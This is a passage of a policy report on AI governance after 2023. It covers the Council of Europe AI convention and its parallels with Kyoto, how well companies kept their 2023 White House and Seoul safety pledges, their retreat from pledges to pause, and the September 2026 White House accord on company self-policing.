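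Stoyanova found that the first two published drafts of the convention covered AI activities by private as well as public actors, and that the negotiators removed this wording in July 2023. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) uses interviews to explain why. The European Commission wanted the convention to cover companies by default and let governments opt out. American negotiators would accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, because Congress had passed no comprehensive law on private uses. With support from Canada, Japan and Britain, the Americans largely won, but the Commission secured a requirement that each party declare how it will deal with companies.

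The Council of Europe keeps governments' negotiating positions confidential, so official records cannot confirm this account. It is still plausible, because Hoxtell also reports that companies contributed little to the negotiations once they realised the treaty would not bind them directly. Civil society groups, which governments had shut out of the drafting sessions, protested that most of the risks came from the private sector.

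Clinton's negotiators accepted a Kyoto target that the United States could not meet without help from Congress. In the AI convention, Biden's negotiators asked for little more than the executive branch could already deliver. US compliance therefore depended less on Congress, but the next president could still undermine it. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which was part of the existing policy that matched the convention.

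### Signed, unratified and ignored

The convention is not in force, although some commentators write as if it were. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the EU is not a member state. As of October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register listed no other ratifications (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Even if the fifth ratification came in December 2026, a three-month waiting period would delay the treaty's entry into force until 1 April 2027.

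The United States has less power to block this treaty than it had to block Kyoto. Kyoto could enter into force only if the countries that ratified it included industrialised states responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After Bush withdrew the United States, the largest emitter, the others could not reach that figure without Russia. The AI convention has no comparable requirement, and any five signatories can bring it into force by ratifying it if at least three are member states. It could therefore enter into force with little effect on the American companies that build many of the most capable models.

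The Dutch register records the US signature on the AI treaty but no ratification, renunciation or declaration about private companies. Trump had left Biden's signature in place for at least twenty months, whereas Bush rejected Kyoto within eight weeks of taking office. Trump also left the treaty out of the January 2026 memorandum that ordered withdrawal from the UN climate convention. According to the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), that memorandum listed 66 bodies and agreements, including the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law.

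The review behind the memorandum covered treaties "to which the United States is a party", and the United States has never been a party to the AI convention, so that omission does not indicate approval. Trump also wrote that he was still reviewing further findings. Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify the convention under Trump. So far, Washington has ignored the convention, neither ratifying nor renouncing it.

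A treaty is better off ignored than renounced, at least if a sympathetic president might take office later. Unlike Kyoto, the AI convention has no fixed target period that could run out, so a president could ratify it in 2029 with the same duties it has today. The president could ask the Senate for consent or, since the convention requires so little new law, might try to accept it as an executive agreement, as Obama did with the Minamata Convention on mercury in 2013.

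The treaty would not be hard to leave after ratification. A party can withdraw by notifying the Council of Europe's secretary general. The withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, whereas leaving the Paris Agreement takes a year. If the United States had joined by then, a notice sent by the president on 20 January 2029 would take effect on 1 May.

### Seventeen senators and a hostile White House

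Before Kyoto, the Senate told Clinton in S. Res. 98 which terms he should refuse. There appears to be no equivalent resolution on AI. The closest is a letter that 17 Democratic senators sent Trump on 23 September 2026, just before Xi's visit. A press release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, describes the letter as a call for a formal agreement with China on guardrails for frontier models.

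The senators wanted the talks to cover standards for developing and testing models, monitoring, human control of autonomous systems, and technical ways to verify that both sides complied. The summit produced a dialogue and an incident channel, but the White House announced no testing standards or verification.

Unlike the 1997 resolution, which had the support of both parties and warned a president against certain terms, the letter came from one party and urged a president to negotiate. Its signatories would provide about a quarter of the votes that a treaty needs. Their signatures don't show how the other 83 senators would vote, since some may support an agreement but prefer not to sign the other party's letter.

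The clearest opposition has come from the executive branch. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, supported dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Kratsios also rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control". The administration has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

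In 1997 the White House wanted a climate treaty, but the Senate opposed the terms on offer. In 2026 some senators want an AI agreement, while the White House accepts talks but resists international rules. A president from the other party could drop that resistance on the first day in office. Neither supporters nor opponents of an AI treaty currently know how the Senate would then respond.

### Why the demand to bind China returns

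Senators worried that if Kyoto's emission limits left out China, its emissions would cancel out American cuts and its companies would take American business. Similar worries apply to AI. If American developers slow down to make their models safer, a Chinese developer could release the dangerous capability anyway and gain customers or military advantages. The military stakes make losing ground to competitors a more serious worry than it was for steel or cement.

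But China's position has changed. In 1997 it was a poor country with low emissions per person, and it had little to gain from accepting a limit to help solve a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. It is now a leading AI developer, and a mutual limit would also restrain its main rival. If the Chinese government feared American systems, it might accept restrictions in return for restrictions on the United States. The demand is therefore more like a condition in arms control than like the Senate's condition on Kyoto.

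China has already signed the Bletchley Declaration and reached two understandings with Trump, so getting it to negotiate is no longer the obstacle to meeting the condition. Showing that China keeps its promises will be harder. Inspectors can estimate a country's carbon emissions from the fuel it burns, but no comparable method would reveal whether a developer had skipped a safety test, so the 17 senators were right to ask for verification.

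American officials have not always wanted China in an agreement. Hoxtell reports that Biden's negotiators tried to make the Council of Europe's convention cover national security, partly so that governments that disregard human rights, such as China's, could not join without restricting their own security agencies. EU governments insisted on exempting national security. The negotiators wanted a club of democracies with common standards, which would not produce the deal between rivals that the 17 senators wanted.

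As with Kyoto, opponents of any limit can use the demand that China accept limits too as an excuse. This is riskier for them than it was in 1997, because the Chinese government might agree. Bessent said that rivalry had nothing to do with the military understanding, but he insisted that American laboratories keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models. He evidently thinks the two countries can agree to restraint where both fear an accident, but not where one of them hopes to win.

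### Climate agreements as a model for AI

Proposals for international AI institutions have borrowed several parts of the climate system. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) discusses an expert commission that would build agreement on the risks, with the UN's climate science panel as one precedent. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) proposes a broad treaty with later protocols on urgent issues, much as the Kyoto Protocol followed the UN climate convention. This sequence gives countries a forum before they agree on hard limits, but a country can join the convention and still refuse the limits, as the United States did with Kyoto.

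The argument for copying the Paris Agreement is that more countries would take part. If each government writes its own plan, countries with different laws can all join, and none has to accept a target its legislature would reject. Supporters can point to Kyoto, whose stricter design kept the United States from ratifying it. The same reasoning shaped the Council of Europe's convention. Hoxtell reports that Germany, France and other EU members preferred a flexible text with many signatories to an ambitious one with few.

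Critics of that choice warned that a treaty without enforceable duties would become a declaration of principles. The outcome so far supports them more than the flexible approach. EU governments gave up binding rules for companies largely to keep the United States in, and the American signature they got has led to nothing. The concession might have worked if the election had gone differently, but negotiators who weaken a text to suit one administration cannot recover the lost provisions when the next one loses interest.

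A Paris-style design also depends on a common unit of measurement, and none exists for the risk of an AI model. Governments can add up their climate plans because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from, and the total shows whether the plans are sufficient. Twenty national AI plans or sixteen company frameworks might each look reasonable, but no one could tell whether they were enough together.

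*The AI Risk Spectrum* contrasts the speed of AI with that of climate change, and this speed creates a further difficulty for agreements. Kyoto's negotiators could set targets more than ten years ahead because power stations last for decades. A limit on AI models written in 2026 could be irrelevant by 2028. This favours agreements that are revised often, although each revision also gives a hostile government another chance to leave or weaken the terms.

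Cooperation is easier on AI than on climate in one respect, because a country keeps more of the benefit of its own efforts. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but shares the benefit with the whole world, which tempts every government to leave the work to others. An unsafe AI system is likely to harm its developer's customers and neighbours early on, so governments have some reason to make their own countries' systems safer even without a treaty. This incentive is weakest for catastrophic risks that would cross borders, where AI most resembles climate change.

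On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. That timetable is short but may be feasible. Governments took more than two and a half years to go from the Berlin Mandate to the Kyoto Protocol, while the Council of Europe's negotiators finished their text about a year after serious talks began in spring 2023. But those negotiators had already spent several years preparing, and they let each government decide the rules for companies.

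The United States is most likely to resist independent oversight, since Kratsios has already rejected any drift towards global governance. Other governments could go ahead without the United States, as they did with Kyoto, but they would be writing rules without the government that has the most authority over American developers. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline.

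## Compliance studies: AI developers' pledges after January 2025

The AI companies' pledges have been through only one change of government so far, Trump's return to office on 20 January 2025. It was a demanding test, because he had campaigned against Biden's AI policy and revoked its main executive order within hours of taking office. The evidence on what followed is uneven. The most careful study of compliance stops three weeks before the inauguration, and much of the rest comes from company web pages, news reports and a campaigning organisation's scorecard.

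### The eight pledges of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the pledges first, on 21 July 2023, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The text, White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises:

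1. Let staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangerous flaws ("red-teaming"), including any that could help people build weapons or break into computers.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy of the model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example through watermarks.
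6. Publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do, and on its safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with major problems such as cancer and climate change.

An outsider can easily check whether a company has published a report, but hardly anyone could say whether it has given "priority" to research. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that the commitments did not explain how test results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still claim to have kept its testing pledge.

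Where the July 2023 pledges mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that this left out any new system that merely matched GPT-4. The word "current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the pledges now cover every leading model. If it means the time of each release, several of the pledges don't apply to a new model that is slightly weaker than the best one available.

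The September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) replaced the industry frontier with the company's own most advanced model as the threshold. That made more sense for a firm such as Cohere, whose new models might never have overtaken GPT-4.

The ambiguity mattered in April 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its usual safety report, saying that the model was not at the frontier. GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4, so OpenAI broke the sixth pledge if "frontier" means the frontier as of July 2023, but not if the frontier moves as newer models are released.

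The pledges have no end date, and the companies said they intended to keep them "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". That condition does not depend on who is president, but it leaves open whose regulations count and who decides whether they cover the same issues. A company could argue that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has replaced part of its promise. But no American law covers all eight subjects, so on the most natural reading the pledges are still in effect. The September 2026 accord is not a regulation, so it does not meet that condition either.

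### What revoking Biden's order ended

Biden's officials always saw the pledges as a first step. When the second group of companies joined, the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans, red-teaming results and plans to acquire large computing clusters, which would have made sharing test results with the government a legal duty.

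The Commerce Department proposed the reporting rule in September 2024. Baker McKenzie's *AI tug-of-war* notes that the rule was not yet final when Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office. Trump also froze unfinished regulations across the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?* explains that the freeze stopped the reporting rule and another that would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

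On 23 January Trump told his advisers to look for anything officials had done under Biden's order that conflicted with his own policy, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*. He also gave his budget director 60 days to revise Biden's guidance on the government's use of AI.

Much survived the rescission of Biden's executive order on AI. Companies could still use the guidance that agencies had already published, and a pilot project that gave researchers access to computing power kept running. The US AI Safety Institute, the government's main office for testing advanced models, also remained. Many people assumed the order had created the institute because it opened the day after Biden signed the order, but The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* notes that it had a separate legal foundation.

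The companies' pledges also remained in place, because the order did not contain them. There is no sign that Trump asked the companies to withdraw them.

The reporting rule is the part of Biden's AI policy that most resembles Kyoto. In both cases, one administration began to create a binding obligation but left office before the last step, and the next abandoned it without having to repeal anything. The pledges had less legal force than the rule would have had, but developers had already made them, so they required no further action from Trump.

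### A baseline from December 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked compliance most thoroughly, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the pledges' wording, and judged each of the 16 signatories on every indicator. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (75.6 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own publications showed that it had done what the indicator described.

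The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17 per cent, eleven scored zero, and none earned full marks. They averaged 34.4 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given real authority to the teams responsible for users' safety. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

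Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92.2 per cent, but those that make no audio or images received the points automatically, which raised the average. The eight that do make them averaged 83.9 per cent.

A company that scored zero on a pledge in this study may still have kept it, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Only the sixth pledge required companies to publish much, and a company has good reason not to describe in detail how it protects its model weights from theft. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The scoring was generous in other respects. For example, Meta's work with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its services prevents it from detecting some abuse.

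The first seven signatories averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early companies' existing practices fitted the pledges better. Economists who studied Clinton's Climate Challenge found a similar gap between early and late joiners, and also had difficulty telling whether pledges changed participants' conduct or described what they were already doing.

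Wang and colleagues published their scores in August 2025, seven months into Trump's term, but their evidence ends on 31 December 2024, 20 days before the inauguration. The study therefore provides only a baseline for measuring how the pledges fared under him. Someone would have to score the same companies on the same indicators again, which should be fairly easy because the researchers released their judgements and the sources behind them. A fall in the scores would still not prove that the change of president had caused it.

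At the baseline, when Biden was still in office, the average signatory could not show that it was keeping even half of the security and flaw-reporting pledges. A pledge found neglected in 2026 may therefore have been neglected before the administration changed.

### A deleted page

About six weeks after the inauguration, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 pledges from its website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company still intended to honour them. By 28 August the pledges were back on the website, where Anthropic (2025) listed them fourth among eight sets of voluntary commitments, under their original White House name.

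The timing suggests that Anthropic removed the pledges from its website for political reasons. The new administration disliked Biden's AI policy and the seventh pledge's language on bias and discrimination, and a company seeking government business might have wanted some distance from both. But a company that feared the White House would be unlikely to have restored the pledges under the same president. A clumsy reorganisation of the website would explain the removal and the restoration equally well. Anthropic restored the page only after public criticism, and doing so took little effort, so the episode is modest evidence of the company's commitment and somewhat stronger evidence that watchdogs can get a company to restore a page.

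Clark's statement and the August list are still affirmations made after the change of government, as the third test requires. There is little such evidence for the other signatories. OpenAI published the full text of its pledges in *Moving AI governance forward* when it made them in 2023, but the page still being online shows only that OpenAI has not withdrawn the text.

### One testing office, three names

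In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda with the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. The memoranda gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the memoranda the first of their kind. The two companies scored on sharing information with the government because of these memoranda.

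The US AI Safety Institute looked vulnerable in early 2025. It had no part in the Paris summit, although an early draft of the announcement of its new name left its responsibilities largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick chose a different name that dropped "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security to justify "censorship and regulations", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*.

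After the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, SSTI, an organisation that follows innovation policy, reported that the centre would still make voluntary agreements with AI developers. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. The centre and the UK AI Security Institute later worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on security flaws in the companies' systems. According to NIST, both companies then described the improvements they had made as a result.

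In May 2026 the centre signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing", but said the parties had renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI action plan. The older agreements therefore survived, though not necessarily on the terms the companies had accepted under Biden.

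On this one indicator, the 2023 signatories seem to have done better under Trump. Two of the sixteen had met it in December 2024. If Wang and colleagues gave Google and Microsoft the same credit for their new agreements, the number would rise to four. xAI would not count because it never signed the 2023 pledges. The best explanation is that models had become more powerful and officials had begun to worry about what they could do. Axios called the new agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

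The White House and the security agencies have also taken a larger role in federal testing. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary, classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities. The order calls for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the head of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

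Later that month, the White House asked for an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get access, and that Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model. In July, Anthropic had still named the British institute among its outside testers.

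In this case, politics is the plainest explanation for the companies' change in conduct. The change reduced outside testing abroad while the administration was expanding it at home. The first pledge requires external testing but does not specify who must do it, so the companies could comply with the White House's request and still keep the pledge. The public lost a check by a government with no stake in the American industry's success.

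The centre now has a third name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists testing and joint research with industry as its purpose. The centre also continues to publish guidance. But PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (November 2026) carried an Associated Press story that officials there had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. This arrangement may make it harder for the centre to publish results that embarrass the president's staff, or to survive after they leave office.

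### The Seoul frameworks

Several signatories of the Seoul commitments published their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, as they had promised, even though Trump was uninterested. Meta published its first framework days before the summit. xAI published a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

Other signatories did worse. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Z.ai had published no framework by June 2026, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. Both companies had signed in Seoul, Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu. Z.ai is Chinese and Mistral is French, so the change of US president is unlikely to explain their failure.

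Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, labelled the release experimental, and published a safety report only weeks later. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge to be open about its testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The Seoul text sets no date for such a report, so both sides could claim to be right, but a report published after release is of little use to anyone deciding whether the release is safe. Commercial pressure to release quickly is a likelier explanation for the delay than politics, since the White House had not asked Google to delay the report.

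The companies that did publish frameworks have kept revising them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller versions as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Google DeepMind's framework now covers models that manipulate people or pursue goals their developers did not intend, apparently in response to new research. Since December 2025, Anthropic has had one document for complying with SB 53 and other rules, and another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, for its voluntary commitments (Anthropic, 2026).

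A company that published a framework in February 2025 was keeping its Seoul pledge, but one that updates its framework in 2026 may be doing so to comply with the law. This makes the pledge harder to evaluate, because less and less of the companies' continued conduct can be attributed to it.

### Why companies dropped the promise to pause

The most important part of the Seoul pledge was the promise to stop work on a model that was too risky. Anthropic had already promised in September 2023 to pause training if a model's capabilities outpaced its safety measures.

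OpenAI loosened its framework first, making its safeguards depend partly on what its rivals did. In April 2025 it added a clause allowing it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to confirm that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly.

Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause in February 2026. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) reports that the company replaced it with a more flexible "Frontier Safety Roadmap", which let the company decide whether to continue. The Future of Life Institute concluded that by June, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitors.

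Anthropic says it made the update to reflect its current understanding of AI and of how to reduce catastrophic risk. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, Anthropic also argued that a developer that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors and do little to reduce the overall risk. The newsletter responds that this reasoning creates a "vicious cycle", because each loosened commitment speeds up development and gives the next company a reason to loosen its own.

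Both arguments can be correct. A single company may gain little safety by pausing while its rivals continue, and all of them may end up less safe because each reasons this way. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, so their existence cannot explain why it changed its mind in 2026. Pausing alone must have come to look more harmful to the company or less useful. Its rivals may have been catching up, it may have had more revenue to lose, or the tests may have proved too imprecise to show when a threshold had been crossed. The prospect of a federal law requiring all developers to pause together had also faded, and the change of government may have contributed to that.

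Direct political pressure is a weaker explanation. Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Department of War over military uses of its models at about the time of the revision, yet it kept its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If it had been giving in to the administration, it would probably have dropped those limits first. AI companies had also begun to retreat from bans on military work before Trump returned to office. OpenAI dropped its general ban in January 2024, and the Future of Life Institute dates the industry's shift from that year.

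Revisions have strengthened some pledges and weakened others. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them. By July 2026 it was publishing reports on the risks of its systems every three to six months and letting outside experts review them. Its page had mentioned neither practice a year earlier. Outsiders learn more from these reports than they did from the old policy, but critics valued the promise to pause because it obliged the company to stop, which the reports do not.

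### What the scorecards can show

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the closest thing to a regular measure of developers' conduct since the change of government. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the top three companies' scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01. No company received more than a D+ on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

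Reviewers called the weakening of pause pledges a "moving goalpost", and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the results as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Yet the leaders' grades have risen since the first edition in November 2024, when Anthropic received a C and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+. Companies have also become more willing to answer questions. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies took part in the institute's survey for the first time in the December 2025 edition.

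Grades could rise while companies retreated from pledges because the index covers safety practices as a whole, and a company can improve its tests and reports while dropping a promise. Grades from different editions are also only roughly comparable, since the institute has changed the companies, the indicators and some of the reviewers. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its list of specific changes to companies' policies is therefore more useful than its grades for judging whether pledges have survived.

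### Politics, competition and learning

At nearly the same time, a president who opposed Biden's AI policy took office, competition among developers intensified, and the models became much more capable. Any of these changes could lead a company to rewrite its promises, and with only one change of government to study, there is no period when just one of them was present.

If the new president were the main cause of developers' retreat from their pledges, American companies should have retreated while foreign ones held steady. Mistral, a French company subject to the European Union's AI law, came last in the index, which counts against politics as the whole explanation. But this evidence is weak, because Mistral is only one company and had never promised as much as Anthropic, so it had less to retreat from.

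The reasons companies give don't settle why they changed their pledges either. A company would probably cite competition or new knowledge whatever its motive, because both sound more respectable than saying the government no longer cares. Internal records could show when managers first discussed a change and what worried them. A second change of government could also provide evidence. If a president who wanted strict rules took office and the companies restored their promises to pause while competition remained as fierce as before, that would suggest the government's attitude had influenced them.

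| Test | Result by December 2026 | What the evidence cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text still stand? | Yes for the 2023 and Seoul pledges. Four developers have weakened their own promises to pause. | Lasting support for the pledges from mere lack of a reason to revoke them |
| Do the government offices still work? | Mostly. The federal testing office has more agreements than under Biden, but less clear independence. | Trump's policy from officials' alarm at more powerful models |
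| Does the company still affirm the promise? | Anthropic did so in 2025. Evidence for most other signatories of the 2023 pledges is thin. | Conviction from a response to public criticism |
| Does the promised conduct continue? | In part. Testing and reporting continue, with gaps and delays. No one has repeated the 2024 baseline. | The effect of the pledges from that of new laws, competition and technical learning |

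## The September 2026 White House accord and the laws that could outlast it

The accord that Trump signed with six AI companies on 29 September 2026 has no legal force. He cannot stand for a third term, so it will lose its sponsor by 20 January 2029, when the next president takes office, even if that president is also a Republican. But several American states and the European Union have written similar duties into law, and a new president would find those much harder to drop.

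### Four layers of control

Trump published the text on his social network the same day as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *AISN #83* (2026). The people who signed with him were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four commitments, which it calls layers. Each company promised to:

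1. Run internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive everyone's reports.

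The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Large banks manage risk in much the same way, with one team applying controls, another checking them, and auditors reporting to the board. But a bank also answers to a supervisor who can fine it or restrict its business. Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce the AI accord. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". They probably could not, since Google has no right to inspect OpenAI's controls or read its auditor's report.

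*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the signatories as saying that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". This is weaker than the 2023 pledges, which the companies said would last until regulation replaced them. Still, a future president who wanted a law could point out that six companies had already conceded that one might make sense.

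Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Zuckerberg proposed the accord to Trump at the state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted it. If so, the regulated industry wrote its own terms, which are therefore probably acceptable to the companies but unlikely to demand much of them.

### Deadlines and the task force

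The September text set no dates. On 3 December 2026, the companies and the administration agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, using a White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
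| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timetable for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a board committee meeting to review compliance, if possible |

Outsiders can at least check whether a company has named an auditor. But Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that the companies only "will aim" to meet the dates, face no penalty for missing them, and have no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on December 31, even if it received no findings before the next presidential inauguration.

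Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials in charge of the accord. He and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run its working group on the accord. Emil Michael of the defence department is building a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological and dual-use risks, and control of models.

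The charter gave the task force 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The White House says the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Its leaders did, however, warn companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, as Stan reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Companies may heed the warning because they want federal contracts and support for their data centres. But that leverage depends on who is president, and a successor could use it for something else or dissolve the task force.

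The task force will communicate with the six companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Faisal. That might help the accord last, since elections do not change who runs a trade body. In 2025, however, the forum's members did not include Nvidia or xAI, which signed the accord, and did include Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign it.

### Supporters, critics and the auditors

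Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Cato generally prefers self-regulation to government rules, so the reservations are more telling than the approval. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

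Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after AI agents had hacked other companies. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. Clinton's climate programmes likewise included steps that companies were already taking or had already promised.

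Critics have also questioned the external audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain business if the government required accredited auditors.

The objection is still sound. The third commitment uses the word "independent" but sets no test of independence. Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays the bill, and no official body inspects AI auditors. American financial auditors worked under similarly loose supervision until 2002, when Congress responded to the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals by creating a board to inspect them and restricting the consulting work they could sell to companies they audited.

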